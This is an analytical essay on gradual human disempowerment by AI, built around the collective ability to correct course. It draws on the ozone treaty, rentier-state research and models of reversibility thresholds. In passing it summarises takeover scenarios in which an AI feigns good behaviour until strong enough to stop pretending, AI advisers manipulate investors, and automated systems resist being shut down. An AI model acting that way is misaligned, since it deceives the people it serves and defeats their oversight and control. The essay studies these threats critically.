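# Losing the collective ability to correct course as the endpoint of gradual disempowerment

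## What it takes for a society to correct its course

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states through many small steps rather than a single seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) to describe a future in which artificial intelligence (AI) outcompetes people at almost everything they now do, from paid work and administration to art and companionship. Firms, governments and individuals would hand these tasks to AI one at a time, for reasons that seemed sensible to them. Kulveit and colleagues think that, together, these choices could leave people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and that the loss could be effectively irreversible.

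The loss could vary in severity. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off, perhaps richer than today, and live on capital or state payments, but they lose their say over what the economy produces and for whom. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs while the economy booms, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

Most writing about catastrophic AI risk is about takeover, in which identifiable AI systems or people seize control, usually over a short period. In the standard story, an AI system whose aims differ from its makers' behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Unlike a takeover, a gradual loss of control need not have culprits who could have been stopped in time. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* illustrates this with an invented hammer factory. The owner likes his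 workers and has known their families for years. Then a competitor installs robots that make hammers faster and for less money, and since most customers want the cheapest hammer, the owner has to do the same or close. Nobody in the story wants to disempower anybody, and shutting down the competitor would not help much, because the next firm faces the same prices.

Societies have drifted into trouble many times and recovered, so the important question is whether people keep the ability to correct course. They need to be able to notice that things are going badly, agree on a change, carry it out, and do all of this again later.

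### The steps of a correction

Someone first has to notice the problem, through instruments, statistics, complaints or plain observation. People then have to judge it bad, which is a separate step because a falling number is bad news only to someone who wanted it higher. Enough people have to agree on a change, and then they have to carry it out, so that factories, offices and households behave differently. They also have to remain able to repeat the process, because first remedies are often wrong or incomplete and other problems will follow.

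A society can fail at any one of these steps while the others work well. It may have excellent data but no way to agree on a response, or it may agree quickly on a decision that nobody carries out. Anyone who claims that a society has lost the ability to correct course therefore has to specify which step has failed.

### Control as setting and getting goals

The phrase "loss of control" is common in discussions of AI, but Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that the people who use it rarely explain what control is. Those people usually mean that an AI's operators can no longer constrain what it does. Chin and colleagues start instead from what people want to get done, giving the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because they cannot cook. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not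 a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, lottery players do not control whether they win, since no honest player can win reliably, and humanity does not control the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does.

Under this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence may stop delivering justice even though no AI system has taken charge of anything.

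Chin and colleagues set four requirements for being in control, including the ability to set goals and to reset them when they fail or stop making sense. A job-seeker who hears nothing back sends more applications, and may eventually decide to retire early instead. Groups find this harder because their members have to choose a goal together, and a group that cannot do so has lost control, however capable its members are.

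A society also needs a working control loop, a concept from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines, organisms and organisations. In a control loop, a system senses its situation, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses the effects of the intervention. For example, a thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heating on and reads the temperature again. Similarly, a government collects statistics, passes a law and continues to collect the statistics. The loop can break at any stage. An indicator may lag years behind the thing it tracks, decision-makers may fail to reach a decision, or the intervention may come at the wrong time.

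A feedback loop can also work as designed and still be too weak for the job. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby used the term "requisite variety" for the idea that a system's range of responses has to match the range of disturbances it faces. A heater that copes with a mild winter but fails in a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do in operation. Only effective variety keeps anyone in control. A powerful boiler set never to run at full power still leaves the house cold in a blizzard. Their political example is a democracy with elections too far apart, or with no way to remove a leader who threatens its foundations mid-term.

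Finally, the goals of a society's parts must fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company, for example, has drivers with goals of their own. It cannot steer every truck from headquarters, so it sets routes and pays bonuses. If the bonus rewards the wrong thing, every driver can earn it while the parcels arrive late.

Most of this fits the steps of a correction. Sensing and carrying out are parts of the loop, agreement is how a group decides and resets its goals, and repetition keeps the loop going. Variety and alignment explain why a change that everyone has agreed on may still not happen. Judgement is harder to fit. People need a goal to judge a situation against, and Chin and colleagues leave it to the goal-setter and the context to decide what counts as plausible and as reliable. A society under slow pressure could therefore pass the test because its people had stopped wanting whatever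 they could no longer get, and so went on achieving their goals. The clause about foregone conclusions excludes the extreme case, where everything people still want would arrive without their doing anything, but a society could give up many of its goals before reaching that point.

### The ozone layer, 1974 to 2026

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. For decades manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into aerosol sprays, foams, refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and free chlorine that destroys ozone. They predicted this from chemistry, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone.

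Measurements showed the damage in 1985, when British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone "hole", a region of extremely low ozone that forms each southern spring. They could recognise it because they had years of earlier readings to compare it with. Similar instruments have collected data at the South Pole since 1962, according to *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026), a release from CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado Boulder. The cause was harder to establish, but *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) treats it as settled that man-made substances are mainly responsible. Judging the hole bad was comparatively easy, because less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

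Governments then quickly adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to control the production and use of ozone-depleting substances, on 16 September 1987. It entered into force in 1989. Every country eventually ratified it, which *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO), describes as rare among treaties. Levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to levels before the ozone hole appeared.

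The parties to the treaty have also had to correct course again, partly because their own remedy created a new problem. Industry eventually replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to phase HFCs down. WMO counts 164 ratifications and expects the phase-down to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), continuous monitoring played a key role in these successive revisions. The parties met again in November 2026 and replenished the treaty's fund for 2027 to 2029, as Tehran Times' *MOP38* reports.

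Recovery is slow. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 values by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies stay in place. More recent reports give later dates. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts the hole's recovery in the 2070s, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research finding that space debris and emissions of chemicals used as industrial raw materials delay recovery by up to a decade. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year. Even on the 2022 dates, the repair comes some ninety years after the warning, so several generations of officials have to maintain the policy for a result that many of them will not see.

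They also have to read the evidence correctly in the meantime, and a single year can mislead. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Someone who saw only those two figures might conclude that the treaty had stopped working. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. A NASA scientist estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 level. That estimate requires decades of records, yet the monitoring network is shrinking, and WMO has warned that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring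 network shrinks* (2026).

The ozone case shows that all the steps can work, on a global scale and more than once. It is weaker grounds for confidence about AI, because CFCs damaged the ozone layer but not the instruments that measured it or the governments that negotiated over it. In gradual disempowerment, the problem would be in the economy, culture and states that people would use to detect it and respond. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, the public turns to the state to protect its economic position, while companies that profit from replacing people use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion.

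### Unused, weakened or lost

When a known problem goes uncorrected, there are three quite different possible explanations, and from outside they can be hard to tell apart.

People may have the capacity to correct course but not use it. Between 1974 and 1987 no global treaty restrained CFCs, although a few governments restricted some uses on their own. Agreement came quickly after 1985, which suggests that most of the means had existed for years. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the world had intrinsic variety but lacked effective variety.

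The capacity may instead have weakened through long disuse, in which case a decision to act is no longer enough. If ozone stations close, a later government that wants the data has to rebuild them first, and it cannot recover measurements for the missing years. Skills can also be lost. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising what AI agents do for them lose the ability to do it, so there may be no human who can fix things when something breaks.

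Rebuilding a society's capacity to correct course is itself a correction of course. People have to notice that the capacity has shrunk, judge that to be bad, agree to restore it and then restore it, all with whatever capacity they have left. If that is enough, the loss is recoverable, however large it is. The threshold of permanent loss is the point after which nothing people can still do would restore the capacity. The size of a loss therefore doesn't determine whether it is permanent. Norway lost nearly all say over its own affairs under German occupation in 1940 and regained it in 1945. A society might also cross the threshold with most of its routine abilities intact, if it lacked the one it needed to recover the rest.

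Norway had allies, but Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global, which would leave no unaffected society to help. Evidence of neglect or fading skills is not enough to support their claim of permanent loss, though either could be an early stage of it.

### Nominal authority and effective control

People might permanently lose the ability to correct course while keeping their offices and rights, which would make the loss harder to recognise. Nominal authority is the formal right to decide, whether or not the decisions have any effect. Effective control is the ability to change outcomes by deciding differently. Because the two often go together, it is easy to take one as proof of the other.

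Some of the researchers behind the CBS News article fear that people will become thoughtless "approvers" of AI systems' work. An official might, for example, sign several hundred AI-prepared benefit decisions a day. She may refuse any of them, so she has full nominal authority. Her effective control depends on whether she has the time and knowledge to pick out the bad ones, and on what happens when she refuses. If a refused case comes back reworded the next morning until somebody signs it, her refusal has only delayed its approval by a day.

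Whether she is in control depends on what would have happened if she had decided otherwise, which is much harder to observe than her record of approvals. A competent supervisor of a very good system would also approve nearly everything, but would still be in control because a refusal would take effect if she had reason to give one.

Control also depends on which outcome is in question. The owner of the hammer factory has effective control over whether his firm buys the robots, but almost none over whether people go on making hammers for a living. If he refuses to buy them, his customers leave and his competitor's robots make the hammers. Chin and colleagues make the general point that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A whole industry of such owners, or a whole electorate, could keep and regularly exercise every formal right it ever had and still have no decision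 available that would change society's course.

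## The argument that people lose influence when institutions no longer need them

Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up in that position because institutions have served them largely out of need. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If AI could do the work and bring in the revenue, firms and governments could manage without most people, who would then lose the leverage that comes from being needed. The argument has six claims:

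1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and their reliance on human work and thought.
3. As they come to rely less on people, both of these weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where they already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do, as recommendation algorithms already do with addictive content.
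5. They affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several drift together, people would probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

The argument assumes AI that can replace people at nearly everything, at lower cost. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to think AI differs from earlier machines. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know what to calculate, whereas AI can increasingly do both. They do not try to prove that replacement will be nearly complete, but they argue more fully that firms and states would adopt such AI if it existed, because they would be under the same pressure as the owner of the hammer factory.

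### Explicit and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well a system, such as an AI or an economy, satisfies what people want. An aligned system in this sense may still be unjust. Explicit alignment comes from people's deliberate efforts to steer a system, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment comes from the system's dependence on people, and nobody has to intend it.

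*Gradual Disempowerment* uses coffee as an example. A customer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup without anyone having to vote for it, because farmers, shippers and baristas all work for reasons of their own and she has money to pay them, mostly from doing useful work herself. In the American figures the paper cites, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century.

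"Gradual Disempowerment" draws on Charles Tilly's argument that rulers who relied on their subjects for labour, taxes and military service came under pressure to build more inclusive institutions. A state that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs motivated soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. Culture also depends on people, because beliefs need living people to hold them. Beliefs that ruin their believers' communities tend to disappear along with those communities.

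Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit kind matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it, which also makes its importance hard to test. They point out that people kept some influence even under the worst regimes, and that regimes which failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. This is suggestive, but it does not separate the effect of institutions needing people from the effects of law, habit or conscience. Being needed is clearly not enough, since slave plantations depended entirely on their workers and did not serve them. People are protected when others need something from them and they can withhold it, so much of the argument depends on whether they could still withhold anything that mattered.

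### Strikes, boycotts, refusals and revolts

A strike works because the employer loses output and cannot quickly replace the strikers. When dockers walk out, ships wait and the port loses money every day. If machines could unload the ships for less, a walkout would cost the port very little and might only lead it to buy the machines sooner. Workers can also deprive a harmful industry of talent by refusing jobs in it, but that industry could use competent AI workers instead.

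Strikes may not lose their force steadily. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which the share of tasks that AI cannot do falls to zero. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If bargaining power follows wages, workers would be strongest just before the decline began, when it would be hard to persuade them that they have a problem.

The effect of a boycott depends on how much of total spending the boycotters control. If households account for 70% of spending, a boycott that withholds a tenth of household spending removes 7% of the total. If their share fell to 10%, with automated firms trading among themselves for the rest, the same boycott would remove only 1%. Kulveit and colleagues expect the household share to fall unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale, because most people earn what they spend by working. Firms that sell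 to households, such as bakeries, would stay vulnerable to boycotts for longer, but a company that builds data centres for other companies would have little to fear from them.

Governments act through officials, police and soldiers, any of whom may refuse an order or carry it out leniently. A government therefore has to avoid antagonising its own forces or doing too much harm to the population they come from. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to appeal to governments partly because the systems would not challenge authority out of personal conviction. This assumes that the government can control them. If it could not, citizens would be no safer, and the government would have lost control too. Developers could in principle build systems that refuse unlawful orders, which would preserve some of the existing restraint on governments.

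Revolt is the last resort, and even the threat of it restrains governments. Its success depends partly on soldiers, who can let a government fall by refusing to defend it. AI surveillance might find organisers before they gather a crowd, and autonomous weapons would not refuse orders unless someone had designed them to. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on existing digital repression, but a state able to stop every uprising before it starts is an extrapolation from that research.

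Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would still make the decisions, but they might rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain existing ones. Checking that advice might require another AI system. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government that did not need its citizens would lose less by taking away their liberties. On this view, the vote is safe only while people could make trouble for whoever removed it. This is contestable, because people may also respect elections out of habit and conviction. Some evidence on the question comes from governments that already need their citizens less than most do.

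### The tax bargain and the rentier state

Rulers who want taxes have often had to give taxpayers something in return, including a say in government. If AI firms produced most of a country's income, its government could raise most of its revenue from them and would have less need to bargain with anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the rentier state, which is funded by payments from abroad, typically for oil, rather than by taxes on its own people. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the idea, which later scholars shortened to "no representation without taxation", to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that such a government could grow without taxing its citizens, which left it freer to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

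*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews the research since 2001 and finds strong evidence that oil helps autocracies last. Between 1960 and 2008, no autocracy with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico successfully became a democracy. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil has a negative effect on democracy. Until 1979, oil states were as likely as others to become democratic, but after that, states without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. This timing fits an explanation based on government revenue, because by 1979 most oil-rich developing countries had nationalised their oil industries, which gave their leaders far more of the money.

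It is less certain that taxation is the reason. In a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, a taxation treatment led people to monitor their officials more closely, while a windfall treatment did not. Comparisons between countries also support the tax explanation, but Ross calls the correlations somewhat fragile. Oil money can also pay for repression or keep an army loyal, and either could keep an autocrat in power regardless of how much tax his subjects paid.

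Some researchers dispute the link between oil and autocracy. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, studied changes within countries and found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with any undermining of democracy. Ross replies that they tested the wrong claim. He argues that a jump in oil income may do little in the short run, but a high level sustained over many years helps an autocracy survive. He and a co-author also overturned the result by adding an indicator for the years after 1980 to the same statistical model.

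Smith and Waldner argue that any such curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They see survivorship bias in the evidence from the small principalities on its eastern shore, because the sample includes only those that lasted. When they correct for this, they find no evidence of a curse.

Whether oil harms existing democracies matters more for the argument about AI, and the evidence is mixed. Ross's review reports that some researchers find that oil stabilises democracies, others find no such effect, and a smaller group finds that it damages democracies that are poorer or have weak institutions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* points out that Norway, Canada and Denmark are major producers and stable democracies. Oil may have a milder effect even in rich democracies. Smith and Waldner describe research on American states, going back to the late 1920s, that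 linked oil and coal income to lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor.

The oil evidence therefore gives fairly good support to the claim that an autocracy with its own income faces less pressure to share power. It gives much weaker support to the claim that an established democracy would lose its freedoms in this way. A defender of Kulveit and colleagues could fairly answer that AI would reduce the need for people much more than oil has. Norway still needs Norwegians as nurses, soldiers and tax inspectors, and no oil state has ever managed without people altogether, so there is also no data on the most important case, a state that can.

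### Why one institution may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that government intervention would be enough if markets stopped serving people, or that public pressure would be enough if governments failed too. One reason is that institutions can influence each other for bad ends as easily as for good ones. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. The incentives to adopt AI are also similar across institutions. Firms and ministries both want cheaper administration, and a lonely person may want an AI companion regardless of what either does.

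Relying on the state to make up for people's lost economic influence can also backfire, because it can leave them more dependent on a government that has less reason to listen to them. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but the government no longer depends on their taxes. It could mistreat them without putting its revenue at risk, while citizens who displeased it would risk losing their income.

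Protecting culture from AI manipulation could create a similar problem. A government that restricts manipulative AI content gains power over what people may say and read. Giving voters more power over the government would guard against abuse of that power, but it would also expose the government to whatever preferences voters had picked up from AI-driven culture.

Kulveit and colleagues show how such a rescue could go wrong, but not that it must. Pensioners in many democracies already live largely on state payments, and politicians court them carefully. If that is because pensioners vote, people without jobs might be safe too. But it may also depend on the millions of workers and taxpayers who vote alongside them and expect to become pensioners themselves. The shifted burden is much more dangerous if votes cannot protect people who have nothing else to bargain with.

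A country could limit AI to preserve its people's influence, but its economy would probably grow more slowly. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries did this, the most powerful economies might be the ones whose people had the least influence.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The drift could stop at relative disempowerment, with people comfortable but without much influence. In government, this might mean less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services, while important decisions moved out of reach of voters and even politicians. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural effects to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, where many artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures are marginal within the states around them. They still count relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no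 longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. Someone who cared mainly about living standards might not share this value judgement.

In absolute disempowerment, people also lose basic freedoms or the means to live. If they made up only a small share of demand, markets might stop producing goods for them that take a lot of land or energy. Food could become unaffordable while entertainment cost almost nothing. Machines might write laws that no citizen could follow without AI assistance. Ideologies hostile to people could do more harm than any have so far, because they would no longer need living believers to spread.

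Relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment only if people without leverage also lose their property and their state payments. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, who considered that people might become too weak to preserve property rights. They also cite Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. The aristocrats are a good example of relative disempowerment but a poor one of absolute disempowerment, since they lost influence but could still feed themselves.

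### From weaker tools to permanent loss

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that gradual disempowerment may undermine the usual ways of correcting course and could leave people unable to recover. They describe problems at every step of a correction. Economic growth could hide the problem, AI-driven culture could change what people judge to be bad or make it harder for them to agree, and those who did agree on a change would have weaker tools for carrying it out.

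Permanence is a stronger claim, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is inconsistent about it. Its conclusion says only that recovery may be impossible, but its summary calls the disempowerment "global and permanent" without qualification. The paper argues at length that each tool would weaken, but says much less about why people could not combine the weakened tools or rebuild them. It leaves future research to find the points at which human influence becomes critically compromised. It also says that people can still intervene today.

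Earlier writers gave more direct reasons why the process might become impossible to reverse. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) observed that machine learning is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Reducing reported crime, for example, is easier than preventing crime, and one way to do it is to suppress complaints. He expected people to notice such failures for a while and choose better measures. Eventually, he thought, choosing them would become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would hand the task to systems that also pursued something easy to measure. Investors who tried to use their profits to change the world might end up surrounded by advisers who manipulated them into believing they had succeeded.

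In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". He said that by then people would have no other options, and that the system could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, centre a fictional story on people's dependence on a "production web". Companies adopt AI managers because the AIs make better decisions, and automated companies prefer to trade with others that work as fast as they do. Eventually firms in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing supply one another without any human input, while selling cheap goods to everyone else. None of them has a commercial reason to protect people. Auditors find no records that a person could follow, and worried board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people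 agree that something is wrong, they rely on the web's factories for their basic needs and cannot stop them, even as farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle.

These scenarios are not evidence, but they suggest two reasons, besides the weakening of strikes and votes, why people might be unable to reverse the change. People might not survive without the system they wanted to stop, or the system might resist. Critch and Russell call the change irreversible, but in their best ending people do shut the production web down, which causes decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. That society would not have permanently lost its ability to correct course. It might still behave for years as if it had, because very few people would vote for a shutdown that could cause a famine.

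## The argument that losing the ability to reverse course is itself the endpoint

A society that could still shut down its automated economy, even if doing so caused a famine, might look the same for decades as one that could not. Several writers think having this ability matters more than how rich or influential people are at a given moment. They consider disempowerment complete once people can no longer recover what they have given up, which they think could happen while people are still prosperous.

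Chin and colleagues describe a small, recoverable loss. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI system, which it said did the work of 700 agents. Service deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. He could make that promise because plenty of people still knew how to do the job. If every company had made the same switch thirty years earlier, he might still have regretted the decision but been unable to reverse it, because nobody would have known how to do the work.

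Chin and colleagues think it is pointless to aim for a world in which nobody ever loses control of anything, because losses of control such as missing a train or a government losing an election are ordinary. They care about whether a failure dies down or grows, and whether people can reset and rebuild afterwards.

How bad it is for a society to lose the ability to correct course depends on how likely it is to make further serious mistakes, and on whether people value directing their society for its own sake. One could object that the ability to recover is useful only if something goes wrong, so it is not obvious what a society that stayed prosperous forever would have lost. Irreversible changes can also be good, as the eradication of smallpox was. But eradicating smallpox left people as able as before to deal with their other mistakes, whereas a society that has lost that general ability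 may not recover from its next serious mistake.

### Losing influence and the means of restoring it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the most explicit definition of permanent human disempowerment, which it distinguishes from human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and every realistic way of regaining it. Nobody has to die or become poorer, and people may keep their formal authority.

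Delegation alone does not meet this definition, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules or the person in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people can in practice, through suitable institutions, shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. People can do this without supervising every action or understanding every component. For example, a town whose water supply runs on software that no councillor understands could pass this test, as long as the council could replace the software without losing the water supply.

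They use two quantities to distinguish present influence from future prospects. *H* describes how much effective influence people have now, from 0 for none to 1 for a great deal. *Q* is the probability that people avoid permanent loss, given that some hazardous process, such as mass delegation to AI, has taken place. An occupied country with strong allies might have a low *H* and a high *Q*, while a comfortable society that was quietly dismantling its last safeguards might have the reverse. Neither number shows that the endpoint has arrived, because people with a low *H* may regain influence, and a low *Q* means that permanent loss is likely, not that it has already happened.

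Sienicki and Sienicki estimate neither quantity, and they say that *H* has no calibrated scale. Their definition is still useful because it shows what someone who claims permanence has to prove. A society's failure to recover by a certain date shows only that the disruption has lasted a long time. A claim of permanence also requires an explanation of why recovery will stay out of reach. The definition also depends heavily on what counts as "realistic". A general strike that would work if a billion people joined it is a way back in some sense, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it is realistic.

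Chin and colleagues put more weight on goals. Humanity as a whole has no government, no agreed objectives and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge as billions of people argue, trade and imitate one another. They therefore describe control at this scale as humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. They think gradual disempowerment could, in extreme cases, irreversibly destroy this capacity, leaving people unable to set goals as well as unable to achieve them.

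They give two reasons that concern recovery. The first is that civilisation has been resilient because its many peoples and institutions have failed at different times and for unrelated reasons. If institutions everywhere relied on a few similar models, they might all make the same mistakes at once, and none would be able to help the others. By late 2025, three companies held an estimated 88% of the market in which businesses buy access to large language models.

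A change in what people want may also outlast its cause. Chin and colleagues cite a field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on roughly 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. One experiment on one platform is little evidence about whole generations, and the users could presumably change their minds again. But it shows that undoing a change in technology need not undo its effects on people, so switching a technology off may not be enough to reverse course.

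### Threats that weaken the response to themselves

The essay *Disempowerment spirals* offers an explanation for why people would let things get so bad without stopping them. A disempowerment spiral is a feedback loop in which a threat reduces someone's capacity to respond to it, which allows the threat to grow and reduce that capacity further. Organised crime can take over a city this way. Criminals intimidate witnesses, corrupt the police and gain a reputation that silences their opponents, and each success makes the next one easier. Similarly, HIV destroys the immune system that would otherwise fight it, and a toxic company drives away the employees most capable of fixing it.

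The essay divides the capacity to respond into three parts that roughly match the steps of correcting course. Reasoning capacity is the ability to notice a problem and work out what to do, coordination capacity is the ability to act together, and implementation capacity is the ability to carry out the response. A spiral may mainly damage one of these. For example, someone who infiltrates an intelligence service damages its reasoning by tampering with information, while political polarisation damages coordination by destroying trust.

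In most of the essay's examples, the damage spreads beyond the original threat. People with untreated HIV often die of infections that a healthy body would easily fight off. Similarly, a society that had lost its capacity to respond to one problem might succumb to a different, ordinary one. This corresponds to the requirement that people be able to correct course again later. It also means that judging a society's position requires looking beyond the threat that first weakened it.

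A disempowerment spiral has a critical threshold, after which the victim cannot regain control without outside help. According to *Disempowerment spirals*, the victim typically crosses this threshold well before it is at its weakest. For example, a country at war may still have an army in the field after losing too much industry to keep making weapons. There may also be several thresholds. In a pandemic, people might first lose the chance to contain the disease, then permanently lose important institutions, and face extinction only at the end. The essay concludes that researchers should pay less attention to the final catastrophe and more to the period when people still have considerable power, but less than they need.

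The essay also suggests that most existential risks, meaning risks of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, are partly spirals of this kind, though it says it has no tight argument for this. Its reasoning is that natural dangers such as asteroids are probably small over the next century and that people currently have a fair amount of power over their environment, so if things went very badly, they would probably have lost some of that power along the way. It adds that stories in which they lose it gradually are easier to think of. A footnote says that one could dispute whether humanity has ever had enough power to lose.

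In all the examples, the threat overcame the response, but many threats strengthen the response instead. Most people who catch chickenpox become immune to it, and the ozone hole led governments to agree on a treaty after years without one. Identifying a feedback loop is therefore not enough to predict a collapse. One would also need to know whether the threat weakens people faster than they contain it.

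### The reversibility threshold

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to estimate the point at which governments lose the ability to reverse course. The paper assumes that AI systems choose much of what officials and voters see, and favour vivid crises over slow problems. Governments then spend on emergencies. Specialists in prevention leave or move to emergency work, and a government with fewer specialists relies more on AI. The paper's "reversibility threshold" is the point beyond which normal institutional processes can no longer undo this loss of expertise. Beyond that point, an institution could still rebuild its expertise in theory, but relying on AI would be so much cheaper that no institution would rationally choose to.

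In Sahoo's model, next year's human capacity *C* depends on this year's:

*C*(next year) = *C*(this year) × (1 − *δD* − *αU*)

Here *D* is the share of decisions that people delegate to AI, and *U* is 1 if they leave their remaining capacity unused and 0 if they use it. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09, based on research on outsourcing and the loss of skills. With complete delegation and unused capacity, a government would lose 17% of its capacity every year and have about 6% left after fifteen years. Sahoo reports that a government reaches the threshold after 15 to 20 years with these settings, after 40 to 50 with slower erosion and after 8 to 12 with faster erosion. Standard safeguards, such as registers through which people can challenge AI decisions, delay reaching the threshold but do not prevent it.

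Sahoo treats the result as robust because every scenario reaches the threshold. But the equation lets capacity fall or stay level, never rise. If people keep delegating a fixed share of decisions, however small, capacity must eventually fall below any positive threshold. The model therefore assumes that people cannot rebuild lost capacity, which is the point in dispute. The dates when the scenarios reach the threshold also vary too widely to be much use as a forecast.

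The paper's historical evidence is no stronger. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and describes this as a fall from about 86% to about 52% of total federal spending. Those percentages cannot be right, because total federal spending was in the trillions throughout. Even a real cut of this size would show only that Congress had not restored the money, which a later Congress could still do.

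There is better evidence that delegation can weaken skills. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which some participants worked on problems with an AI assistant that the researchers then withdrew without warning. In a task on fractions, these participants then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. This supports the claim that capacity can erode, but it doesn't show that the participants would have had trouble relearning fractions.

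Sahoo's threshold is also easier to cross than the threshold for permanent loss, because "normal institutional processes" presumably exclude revolutions and perhaps general strikes. A society might have no ministry willing to pay for human expertise but still have citizens who could force the government to pay for it. That society would be past the reversibility threshold, but it could still restore its capacity.

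### The threshold in viability theory

Mathematicians can describe such a threshold more exactly using viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed to study whether a changing system can stay within acceptable limits. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) applies it to problems as different as landing an aircraft and managing renewable resources. A viability problem has four parts: the possible states of the system, the rules by which it changes, the policies available to whoever is steering it, and the set of acceptable states.

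Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, set out the two main concepts:

- The viability kernel is the set of acceptable states from which at least one policy keeps the system acceptable for ever.
- The capture basin of a target is the set of states from which at least one policy brings the system to that target in a finite time.

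A society can recover if some available policy would bring it back to an acceptable state in which it could then remain. The states from which this is possible form the capture basin of the viability kernel, and the threshold is the edge of that set. The ability to remain matters because a society might get back to an acceptable state for a few years and then have no way to stay there.

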